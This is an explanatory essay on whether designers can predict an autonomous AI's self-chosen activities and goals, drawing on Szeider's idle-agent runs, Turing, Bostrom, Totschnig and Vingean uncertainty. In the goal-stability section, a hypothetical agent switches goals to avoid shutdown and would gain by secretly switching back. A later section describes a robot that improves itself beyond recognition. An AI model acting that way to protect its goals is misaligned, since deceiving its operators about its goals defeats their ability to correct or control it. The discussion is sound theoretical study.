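# Can designers anticipate what an autonomous AI would choose to do?

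## The question and what "anticipate" can mean

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave AI agents a memory, a way to message a human operator, and a standing instruction that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Suppose someone had asked the agents' designers the day before to write down what the agents would do.

An agent here is an AI model that runs in a loop, with tools and often a memory, so that it can act over many steps. People nearly always give such agents a task. An agent's self-chosen activity is what it does when neither its user nor its operator has set one, and people disagree about what that would look like in a capable system. Some expect recognisably human pursuits, because engineers train today's models largely on human writing. Others expect pursuits that no designer would have foreseen, or could even have conceived. The disagreement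 goes back to a remark by Ada Lovelace in 1843 and Alan Turing's answer to it in 1950. It would matter most for a system with full autonomy, meaning it can decide its own final goals (those it pursues for their own sake) rather than just work unsupervised towards goals that somebody else chose.

Much of the disagreement is about what "anticipate" means. The designers in the example could be wrong about their agents in several ways, and an error of one kind is weak evidence of an error of another.

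### Four levels of anticipation

An agent's exact actions, such as which tool it uses first or which words it writes, are the hardest thing to forecast. One of Szeider's agents, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to predict its own. After spending several cycles (rounds of the loop) writing a description of itself, it predicted that its first action in cycle nine would be to send the operator a message about predictability in complex adaptive systems. Instead, it first read its stored self-description. The agent attributed this to a strong pull to re-ground itself before acting, but that explanation deserves little weight because it came from the same system that had just mispredicted its own behaviour. In cycle ten, the agent made a coarser prediction, that its next first action would be internal (using its memory) rather than external (sending a message). Szeider's runs stopped after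 ten cycles, so this prediction was never tested.

Forecasting the kind of activity is easier than forecasting the specific activity. A designer who predicted that an idle agent would set itself a research project would have been right about a run on OpenAI's o3, which spent its time on algorithms modelled on ant colonies, without having to predict the topic. Similarly, in *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put an AI coding assistant in charge of a body on a digital island, with a minimal instruction that named no task. Activities such as stacking blocks recurred across thirteen agents whose histories otherwise diverged. But a forecaster can make such forecasts safe by making them vague. "It will write something" was bound to come true of agents whose only tools were a memory and a message line. A forecast of the kind of activity is useful only if the forecaster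 fixes the list of kinds in advance and some of them might not occur.

A designer might also try to anticipate the goal of an activity. The same notes on ant colonies could serve a final goal, if the agent wants to find things out for their own sake, or an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with another. The agent might also have been doing as it was told. This is possible in Szeider's set-up, where the standing instruction described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent that explores under that instruction has arguably treated it as a task. So a designer could forecast the research project correctly and still be wrong about why it happened. A designer could also be right about the goal but unable to predict the actions. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger opponent can be confident that the opponent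 will win and have no idea of the next move, which theorists call Vingean uncertainty.

The weakest forecast is that the AI's goal will be one humans can conceive of. This requires only that the designer could understand the goal once somebody had shown or explained it. A designer could fail to predict the act, the kind of activity and the goal, and still be right about this. The forecast would have held for the activities of Szeider's agents, since a reader can easily follow the ant algorithms and the musings on self-prediction. It is harder to tell from a transcript what goal, if any, lay behind those activities.

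The levels matter because predictions at the level of the exact act often fail, whether they concern agents, people or the weather. Concluding from these failures that an AI might have goals beyond human understanding takes several further steps, and each needs its own evidence.

### Unlike, unpredicted, beyond conception

People often make three claims together about an AI's self-chosen activity: that it is unlike anything a person would do, that nobody predicted it, and that it is beyond human conception. But one of these can fairly easily be true while another is false.

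An activity can be unlike ours without being unpredictable or hard to understand. Turing (1950) mentions a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly. No person would choose to pass the time that way, but whoever wrote the program knew exactly what it would do, and anyone can understand it.

A coin toss is unpredictable without being alien. Turing gave a better example from computing, a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. Observation was not enough to predict the replies, even though a person with the program could have worked them out on paper.

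It is harder to think of an example of activity that is beyond conception yet familiar and predictable. A dog may know to the minute when its owner will sit down at the desk, and sitting is something dogs do too, but no explanation could make the dog understand what a tax return is. Similarly, a machine might water a garden every morning at six for a purpose that no human could grasp. This example does not fully separate being beyond conception from being unfamiliar, because a purpose we could not understand even after an explanation is unlike ours, however ordinary the watering looks. The reverse does not hold, since many purposes unlike ours, such as a spider's, are easy to understand.

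In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix (2018) comes close to treating a machine morality unlike ours as one we could not conceive of. She argues that humans hold much of their morality as habit, anchored in bodily feeling, and that it takes a certain kind of shock to dislodge it. Computers have no habits in this sense, so their moral outlook will change by a different mechanism. She concludes that the two outlooks will drift apart until humans probably cannot make sense of the machine's, and she takes this prospect as reason enough to doubt that autonomous moral agents are desirable. The early steps are plausible, but a different mechanism of change does not by itself make the result unintelligible. Historians explain moral codes that they find repellent, and people follow proofs that a computer found by a route no mathematician would take. Delacroix would need to show that the outlooks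 will drift so far apart that no explanation could make the machine's intelligible to humans.

Whether an act is "unpredicted" also depends on the observer. An act can be new to the person who built an agent but routine to someone who has read a thousand transcripts from the same model. The term means very little without a named observer and some record of what that observer expected.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

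The Analytical Engine was Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical calculator, but nobody built it. In 1843 Lovelace published an English translation of an account of the engine, with seven long notes of her own. In the last, Note G, she explained step by step how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a well-known sequence in mathematics. She opened the note by warning against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. It "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, but it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

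Lovelace's claim was about where the ideas come from, and had little to do with whether people could foresee every result. In an earlier note, she allowed that someone might invent mathematical laws arbitrarily, set the engine to work on them, and get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

Lovelace's remark became part of a dispute about prediction a century later, through the physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024), Hartree wrote to the *Times* in November 1946 to object to the phrase "electronic brain", arguing that the new machines could do only precisely what their operators instructed. He strengthened the point with Lovelace's words in a 1949 book. Gonçalves explains in *Lady Lovelace's Objection* that the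 two men wanted different things from computers. Hartree valued their speed of calculation for work in physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing was thinking of biology and cognition. So when Turing took up "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in 1950, he was answering Hartree as much as Lovelace.

Turing agrees with Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but adds that this does not show such a machine is impossible. To the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new, he replies that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted. He then answers a version of the objection he considers better, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He writes that machines often surprise him, largely because he does not calculate carefully enough what to expect. In a hurry, he assumes that the voltage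 at one point is the same as at another, forgets that he assumed it, and is surprised by the result.

Turing expects his critic to reply that the surprise comes from a "creative mental act" by the observer, for which the machine deserves no credit. He answers that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the source is a man, a book or a machine. If that act means the machine deserves no credit, then a man who surprises us deserves none either. The critic then needs some other difference between man and machine, and Turing thinks the search for one will lead away from surprise and back to consciousness. This argument does not prove that machines originate anything, but it leaves the question as open for machines as it is for humans who surprise each other.

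Turing thinks the objection rests on a mistaken assumption, to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. In his 1951 BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he grants that a computer does only what we order it to do, but says we can give an order without knowing what will follow from it, just as we can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

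Delacroix finds Turing's 1950 reply "a bit quick", and she has a point. People use "surprise" for anything they failed to expect, and also for what makes them revise their understanding of the world or of themselves. Turing's voltages are surprises only of the first kind. Delacroix discusses two measures used in machine learning that capture something like this difference. *Shannon surprise* measures how unexpected an observation is under the model one already has. It equals −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave the observation. *Bayesian surprise* measures how much the observation changes one's beliefs about which model is right.

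If you are certain that a coin is fair, every toss carries one bit of Shannon surprise and no Bayesian surprise, however many times you toss it. Suppose instead you think it equally likely that the coin is fair or has two heads. A head is then less unexpected (its probability is 3/4, so about 0.42 bits), but it changes your beliefs, raising the probability of two heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Delacroix notes that philosophers may doubt whether any number captures what it is to have one's view of the world upset, and the doubt is fair. Still, the two measures make clear what is missing from Turing's reply. An agent's exact acts could keep surprising its designers indefinitely, like tosses of a fair coin, without giving them any reason to change their minds about what kind of thing it does or what its goals are.

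### How a language model comes to act

Lovelace's remark fits a machine when a mathematician has planned its every step. Turing conceded in his talk that people mostly used computers this way in 1951. Nobody plans a language model's steps like that, but the people who make and deploy one make choices at five points.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of mostly human text. The developer chooses the text and the size of the network, but not each thing the network learns from it. In *post-training*, the developer chooses which behaviour to encourage and trains the model further, shaping it into an assistant with a particular character. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the international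 scientific report on AI safety.

The *system prompt* is standing text that the model receives before anything else and that sets its role and conditions. Szeider's was a few short paragraphs long and ended with "Enjoy!"

*Sampling* is the step in which a program picks each next token, using the probabilities the model assigns to every possible token. A setting called temperature controls how readily the program picks less likely tokens; at zero it always picks the most likely one. Szeider kept the temperature between 0 and 0.2, so sampling added little randomness. Yet the three runs on xAI's Grok 4, all at temperature zero, differed. The model philosophised about its own nature in one, experimented on itself in another, and worked on building a project in the third. So low randomness in sampling does not guarantee the same activity each time. Perhaps small early differences, such as in an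 operator's reply, grew over the cycles.

The last element is the *agent loop*, the program that runs the model repeatedly and connects it to tools. In Szeider's loop, the agent's closing note from one cycle became the input to the next, which carried memory between cycles, and the operator wrote only in reply to the agent. Designers can predict much of what an agent will do from the tools they give it. Szeider's agents could not run code, so the o3 agent wrote a simulation of its ant algorithm and then had to check it by thinking it through. Cloos and colleagues gave their agents a body, which the agents used to climb hills.

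"The designers" can therefore mean the developers who trained a model or the person who built the system that runs it. In Szeider's experiment, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google trained the six models, while Szeider wrote the prompt, set the temperature and built the loop. A developer would base a forecast on the training and on how the model behaves elsewhere, while a builder would rely on knowledge of the prompt and the tools. The builder may well be surprised by something the developer has seen many times, and the developer may fail to foresee an activity that the builder's prompt all but requested. Anyone who claims that "the designers" did not see something coming should say which designers they mean and preferably cite a forecast made before the run.

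## Whether a truly autonomous AI would choose its own final goals

Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it decides how fast to go, which lane to use and when to brake, even though it does not decide where to go or whether driving is worth doing. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) points out that philosophers usually mean something stronger by the word. For Kant, an autonomous being gives itself the law it acts on. An AI that was fully autonomous in this sense might decide for itself to pursue knowledge or justice.

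If the car's builders managed to give it the goal they meant, it can surprise them only in how it pursues that goal. If a fully autonomous system sets its own final goal, its designers have to predict the goal as well. If they get the goal wrong, they will probably also mispredict what the system does to pursue it.

### Why a rational agent would keep its goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2001 that a rational AI would have no reason to change its final goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, later made versions of the same argument. The argument applies to an agent with a *utility function*, which scores every possible outcome by how well it meets the agent's final goal. The agent predicts the results of each available action and takes the one with the highest expected score. Rewriting its utility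 function is one of these actions, and the agent can judge it only by its current function.

Suppose an agent values only paperclips, and someone offers to rewrite it so that it values only thumbtacks. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 100 paperclips. If it switches, it expects its future self to make 500 thumbtacks and, as a by-product, 10 paperclips. The agent judges the offer by its present goal, so it compares 100 paperclips with 10 and declines, even though its future self would score the switch at 500. People reason like this too. Someone who abhors murder would refuse a pill that would make her enjoy killing, however much she would enjoy it afterwards.

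The argument covers only agents that judge their future by their present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the worry that a highly intelligent system might swap its goal for something easier to achieve. An agent would do this if it cared only about scoring high later, under whatever goal it then had. It would compare 100 with 500 and choose the thumbtacks or, for an even higher score, rewrite itself to value something it already had.

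Even these agents sometimes have reason to switch. Suppose the paperclip agent learns that its operators will turn it off with probability 0.95 unless it accepts the thumbtack goal, and that it will make nothing once it is off. Keeping its goal now yields an expected 0.05 × 100 = 5 paperclips, while switching still yields 10, so the agent switches to get more paperclips. It would do better still if it could secretly arrange to switch back later. Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in deals. It might already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might discard a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and will hardly ever matter.

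The argument also concerns only what an agent would knowingly choose. Dennis (2020) observes in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, because such a model would have to be as complex as the world. An agent that would never choose to change its goal might therefore change it by accident. She adds that practical systems often settle for an action that is good enough, or prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected score. Such systems could sometimes change their goals deliberately.

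If an agent fits the description, its final goal would be easier to forecast than almost anything else about it. Bostrom says that if designers can engineer a stable goal, we can predict something about an AI before it exists by considering who will build it and what they will want it to do. But many systems do not fit the description. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that neural networks, like humans, are not designed around a utility function. Szeider's agents ran on neural networks, so the argument gives little reason to expect that they had a fixed final goal to protect.

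### Whether learning about the world could change the goal

Totschnig thinks the argument fails even for an AI that starts out with a definite goal. He begins with two objections that he does not consider decisive, granting that the replies to both have some force. The first is that people change their final goals, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote her life to her family, so machines should be able to do the same. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left people with a muddle of competing drives, so most people never had a single final goal to change. The second objection is that refusing ever to reconsider a goal looks stupid. Defenders reply that this objection expects machines to share our sensibilities.

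Totschnig mainly objects to the argument's assumption that what an agent ultimately wants is separate from what it believes about the world. People have to state a goal in some terms, and a machine understands those terms through its picture of the world. A general intelligence keeps learning, so its picture changes, and its understanding of the goal may change too. Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which an AI that maximises paperclips has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. The AI must then decide whether another piece of bent wire would still be a paperclip. If it decides that it would not, it will leave most of the universe alone. Totschnig thinks technical definitions do not remove the problem. Scientists define the metre by light, vacuum and the second, which all depend on theories that might turn out to be confused.

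The best test of the objection is a goal about something that does not exist. In the early eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and that charcoal was rich in it. Suppose they had built a learning machine with the goal of storing as much phlogiston as possible, and the machine discovered that phlogiston does not exist and that burning takes up oxygen instead. It might stop, since nothing can achieve its goal. It might keep piling up charcoal, because that is what its makers would have pointed to as a store of phlogiston. Or it might try to infer what they would have wanted if they had known about oxygen, and end up looking after the fuel supply. Totschnig says that in any such case the result would differ significantly from what the goal's designers had in mind. That overstates it a little, since these chemists would have more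 or less expected a large heap of charcoal. But they could not have predicted from the goal's wording which of the three outcomes they would get.

Defenders can reply that the machine kept its old goal and learned what that goal meant, rather than choosing a new one. In a footnote, Bostrom says that an agent whose basic picture of the world changes might restate its goal in the new terms. The agent would have to decide how to do this, as a translator does when a word has no equivalent in her own language, but it would still be working from the old goal.

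Totschnig answers that we cannot predict how a learning AI will come to see the world. Human worldviews have varied enormously, and a superhuman AI's might be stranger than any of them. So he thinks we should count its reinterpretation as full autonomy "for all practical purposes". But an agent can end up with a goal that nobody could have predicted without having chosen it, just as a landslide can take an unpredictable path without choosing it.

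His objection does show that designers can know the wording of a goal without knowing what a better-informed system will do with it, even if the system reasons perfectly and never abandons the goal. This matters more for a goal like "Serve humanity" than for "Stack these blocks," which leaves little room for reinterpretation. According to Totschnig, even his opponents accept that an AI would have to learn what "serve humanity" means and that we cannot easily foresee what it would conclude. Still, people could understand the resulting goal even if they had failed to predict it, just as a chemist in 1720 could have understood everything the phlogiston machine did once someone had explained oxygen to him.

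Totschnig also makes an argument, which he considers incontrovertible, about whether the AI would accept its goal as valid. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that its own values supported. Those values would depend on where values come from, which philosophers have not settled. They might be objective facts, or come from the AI's own reason, its evolution or its will. Totschnig thinks that on any of these views we should expect the AI to change the goal it was built with.

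The weak step in this argument is the assumption that an agent will give up a goal once it understands that nothing supports it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it. The paperclip agent might follow Totschnig's reasoning and agree that no principle supports making paperclips. Switching would still mean 90 fewer paperclips, and paperclips are all it cares about. Totschnig could respond that an agent which sees its goal as groundless no longer really has that goal. The dispute is then about whether recognising a reason can move an agent that did not already care about anything connected with it. Philosophers have disagreed about this since at least Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire.

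Totschnig also accuses his opponents of picturing future AI as a version of today's machines, which blindly carry out their tasks. He may in turn have projected a human self-image onto a machine. His general AI examines its purpose, finds it wanting and reorients its life, much as thoughtful people do, or like to think they do. His picture could still be accurate, and training on human writing may help to make it so. But the resemblance to humans is not evidence that general intelligence by itself leads a system to reconsider its purpose.

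### When a goal is the machine's own

An AI could have a final goal that nobody gave it without having chosen that goal, since a memory fault could also replace one goal with another. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler asks what a machine would need, beyond having such a goal, before we should take seriously the fear of a superintelligence with goals of its own.

Wheeler starts from three conditions for autonomy proposed by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI. The mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour should be shaped by its past experience, so that two agents built alike might respond differently to the same situation. Those mechanisms should also arise partly from within the agent instead of following an outside design. Wheeler illustrates this with a computer simulation in which each bird follows a few simple rules about its neighbours' distance and speed. A flock forms and steers around obstacles,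 although no rule describes the flock. Self-organisation is not enough, since slime moulds and some chemical reactions show it too, so Boden also requires that the agent be able to reflect on its mechanisms and change them.

Wheeler thinks that a fully autonomous agent must also arrive at its own life-plan and revise it as it learns. It needs a governing set of values, desires and beliefs that it can add to in response to evidence. He suggests that *Bayesian inference*, a standard method for updating probabilities in light of new evidence, might let a machine do this. He leaves open what would make a life-plan the agent's own, and whether forming one requires consciousness. These are large gaps, because he set out to answer whether a machine's goals are its own.

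Boden's conditions come in degrees, and today's agents satisfy them a little. Szeider's agents wrote notes that shaped what they did in later cycles, so their behavior depended partly on their own history. But the developers had finished training the underlying models before the runs began. The Gemini agent that wrote a description of itself could revise the description but not the network that produced it.

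The historian Michael Bess thinks that autonomy brings unpredictability, although neither Boden nor Wheeler makes unpredictability a condition of autonomy. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, he imagines a robot with human-level intelligence and human-like motives that looks for ways to improve itself. It redesigns its body and software, becomes smarter, and repeats the process. The third round takes about half as long as the first, and within weeks nobody can recognise the robot. Bess calls such beings "fundamentally unpredictable, at an ontological level", because we cannot know or control what they will turn themselves into.

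"Ontological" is too strong a word, because it suggests that the robot's future is unsettled in itself, whereas the story shows at most that people could not work it out. People who saw only the replies of Turing's small program on the Manchester computer could not predict its next ones either, though nothing about the program was unsettled. The robot's goal stays the same throughout. Bess says that its designers made it regard self-improvement as highly worthwhile, and it never stops to ask whether to continue, as the argument that rational agents keep their final goals would lead us to expect. So in his own example the robot's form and abilities become unpredictable, but an observer could still correctly predict what it was trying to do.

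Bess would probably reply that a truly autonomous robot would sooner or later question its designers' goal too. He argues that we must choose between limited machines we control and powerful ones that would revise whatever moral code we gave them. On this view, any machine that kept its code would count as a sophisticated automaton, so an autonomous machine escapes its designers' intentions by definition. This definition leaves out a machine that examines its original values and decides to keep them, as people sometimes do with the values their parents taught them.

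### Whether intelligence brings particular goals with it

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This implies that designers cannot infer an AI's goals from its intelligence, by which Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever.

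Armstrong defends a narrower version because the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes twenty years to look up would cripple the agent that had it. He sets such goals aside and claims that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal. He argues that anyone who denies this about a given goal must believe that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive would still fail to build an efficient machine that pursued it. That is hard to believe about a goal such as making paperclips. He also points to the range of motives among humans, who include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists.

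The orthogonality thesis is about which AIs could exist, so it gives designers little information about which one they will get. Armstrong thinks its main practical value is as a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals. The thesis also doesn't make an AI's goals unpredictable, because developers do not pick a mind at random from all the possible ones. Bostrom discusses several ways to predict a superintelligence's motives, one of which is to identify instrumental goals that would serve many different final goals. The final goals in his examples are also easy to understand, even those few people would share, such as counting sand. The thesis allows for nearly any goal, so it probably allows for some that humans can't conceive of, but it gives no reason to expect them.

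Some philosophers think that intelligence makes an agent more likely to adopt moral goals, which would make its goals more predictable. Dung sets out several arguments for this. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system that reasons better than we do about everything else should also reason better about morality, and so should see that paperclips are not worth devoting everything to. Peter Railton argues that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, in which case developers could not easily remove one ability without damaging the other.

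Olle Häggström offers an argument from metaethics, the study of what morality is. The first premise is that there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion and that can be known. The second is moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If both premises are true, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. The premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% towards some form of internalism. But Dung notes that believers in objective moral truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer specialists hold both views than one might expect from the two figures.

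Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about the conclusion. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and go back to making paperclips. He similarly replies to Häggström that a professor of ethics could know exactly what people ought to do and never be moved to do any of it. A strict internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, but would deny that the professor's moral judgements are sincere. Similarly, if a machine agreed that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

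These replies defeat the claim that a superintelligence must be moral. They are less effective against Railton, whose argument requires only that intelligence and moral responsiveness tend to develop together. Whether they do depends largely on how training works. Dung points out that developers can train systems to excel at pursuing almost any reward they specify, which counts against Railton. But he leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce a system that can handle a wide range of complex tasks.

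If Railton is right, designers could predict that a very intelligent AI would have moral goals, but they would know what those goals were only as far as they knew what morality requires. Similarly, a slave-owner who correctly predicted that his great-grandchildren would be better people than he was might still have been astonished that they had abolished slavery.

### Autonomous people are often predictable

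Ordinary experience suggests that people can be both autonomous and predictable, although Totschnig and Bess both treat full autonomy and unpredictability as if they belonged together. A woman who has thought hard about eating animals might stop for reasons that she worked out for herself and would give up if someone showed her they were bad. Her friends can order for her in a restaurant because they understand her reasons. They know that she will turn down a free steak and that she will probably be polite about it. If she ate whatever she fancied each evening, they would predict her choices less well, but she would hardly be more autonomous, since even a coin, which is less predictable than she is in either case, has no autonomy.

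Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues that someone can sometimes control a self-governing agent without undermining its autonomy, by arranging the circumstances so that it will respond predictably. For example, a host who wants a vegetarian to come to dinner can cook lentils. Wheeler also notes that an autonomous agent may leave a decision to chance so that a competitor cannot anticipate it. The agent would not need to do this if autonomy alone made it unpredictable.

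Dennis, a computer scientist, doubts that an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines an AI that always seeks the good of humanity but changes its lesser goals as circumstances change, making paperclips until there are enough and then turning to something more useful. She thinks many people would call this AI fully autonomous, although its final goal never changes. This loosens the definition, since the AI did not choose that final goal. But even on the strict definition, a fully autonomous AI might never change its final goal, if it could change it but found it good each time it reconsidered.

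The vegetarian's friends have known her for years and are human themselves, while the designers of a new kind of AI may have neither advantage. The designers would also have the harder task of predicting which values the AI would adopt, which is like predicting at the woman's birth that she would become a vegetarian. But these difficulties come from what the designers don't know, and they would face the same problem with an unfamiliar machine that had no autonomy. Unlike the friends, designers can also run experiments. They can start a hundred copies of an AI in the same condition, give each of them time to reconsider its goals, and compare the results. If nearly all the copies settle on the same goal, the designers can predict the next copy's goal with some confidence, even though each copy reached it by its own reasoning. If every copy settles on a different goal, the designers will at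 least know that they can't make such a prediction.

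## What theory says about predicting a more capable agent

Designers who know what goal an AI settles on, say from running a hundred copies of it, still have to predict how it will pursue that goal. They may well fail if the AI is better than they are at finding ways to reach it. The novelist Vernor Vinge met a version of this problem when he tried to write about minds greater than ours. In 1993 he described science-fiction writers who "felt an opaque wall across the future". *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) treats this remark as an early recognition that superintelligent machines would make the future hard to predict.

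### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states a general rule that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers could have worked out its move in every position in their heads, they could have made those moves themselves and played as well as it did. They were much weaker players than Deep Blue, so they could not have predicted its moves.

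Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, and as they improved it, they had more reason to think it would succeed. Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer therefore becomes less sure of an agent's next action but more sure of the result as the agent improves.

In chess, a stronger player's win can be much easier to predict than her moves. Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The expected score is 0.5 for equal players, about 0.91 for a player with a 400-point advantage, and about 0.99 for one with an 800-point advantage. Suppose an observer can narrow each of the stronger player's 40 moves to five plausible candidates but no further. That leaves 5^40 possible sequences, or about 9 × 10^27. If the five candidates always look equally likely, each move carries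 about 2.3 bits of Shannon surprise and the whole sequence about 93 bits. If we treat 0.99 as the chance of a win, a win carries about 0.01 bits.

*Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a thought experiment to show that confidence about the result comes from knowing that a player picks every move in order to win and is very good at it, rather than from forecasts of individual moves. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for every chess position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities, so his forecast on every turn is the same for the computer as for Kasparov. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Kasparov makes the same move, Yudkowsky has probably missed something and becomes surer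 that he will lose.

The same pattern appears in machines with little or no intelligence. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature next week. She needs to know the setting to do this, but not when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather.

If an AI picks its own goal, its designers no longer have a known goal from which to predict the result. Suppose that Deep Blue had decided for itself whether to win or lose, and that its programmers thought the two equally likely. They would expect it to score about 0.99 if it tried to win and close to 0 if it tried to lose, so about 0.5 on average, the same as for a coin toss. Making it stronger would not help them, because strength makes a machine more likely to achieve its goal without revealing what that goal is. A machine free to choose any goal might also ignore winning and losing and try to arrange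 the pawns in a pleasing pattern, in which case the programmers would not even have a complete list of possible results.

Vinge's principle is also less relevant to self-chosen activity than it first appears. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it a fundamental challenge for AI alignment that our uncertainty about a system's actions grows as the system becomes more capable. Yampolskiy similarly suggests estimating how surprising an agent will be from the gap in intelligence between it and the predictor. This is plausible when the agent is searching for the best way to achieve something difficult. But being good at chess doesn't make a grandmaster's choice of lunch harder to predict, and an idle agent that writes about ant colonies rather than bees may be making a similar kind of choice. Szeider's Gemini agent mispredicted its own first action, even though there was no gap in intelligence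 between predictor and agent.

### How much an observer can learn by watching

If designers don't know an agent's goal, they can watch the agent and try to infer what it will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly how much an observer can establish this way. They consider an agent that has an internal model of the world and takes whichever decision it expects to score best. They first assume that the observer knows what the score measures, and that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer must then predict what the agent will do after the environment changes. They call the agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can provably rule out at least one of the available decisions, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all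 but one.

The paper's main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which naturally have blood pressure at a certain level. The AI then moves to a clinic where a separate drug holds every patient's blood pressure at that level. Under one model that fits everything the observer has seen, the first treatment will now work for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. Under another model that fits equally well, the figures are 80% and 40%. The models can differ because the earlier data never showed how the other three types would respond at that blood pressure. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

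The AI's choice is even harder to predict when the observer is unsure of its goal. Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest advantage that the second treatment could have over the first in the AI's estimation, across all the models that fit the data. If this minimum were above zero, the observer could rule out the first treatment. When the observer knows the goal, it is −0.4. The AI might instead have its own idea of health, which agrees with the observed measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure indicates that a patient is well. The minimum then falls to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the observed measure, the minimum is −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can learn nothing from the data about the AI's choice. The same is true if the AI learns that part of its environment has changed but not how.

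Observers of an AI that selects a new final goal are in something like this last position, unless they have another source of information about its goals. But these results are about what an observer can prove, and they treat every model that fits the data equally, however far-fetched. An observer who judges some of the models unlikely can still make a forecast without proof, as weather forecasters do, and may usually be right.

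### An impossibility proof and its limits

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a four-line proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
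2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof rules out predicting every decision exactly, but not predicting most of them, or predicting only what kind of thing the AI will do. A forecaster can correctly predict that the AI will spend the night on mathematics without being able to do the mathematics herself. Yampolskiy accepts this. He says that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find the exact future state is to run the rules step by step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the large-scale pattern can still be predictable. Much of what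 people want to know about an idle AI is at this larger scale.

The argument that anyone who can predict decisions could also make them depends on how long the prediction takes. A reader of Arbital's entry pointed out that a person could, in principle, carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its exact moves. If a machine examines 100 million positions in a second and a person needs a minute for each, she would take about 190 years to reproduce one second of the machine's calculations. Even a poor chess player could find the right move this way, but far too late to use it in a game. Arbital's entry allows for this by stating that programmers give up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof needs a similar condition but doesn't include one.

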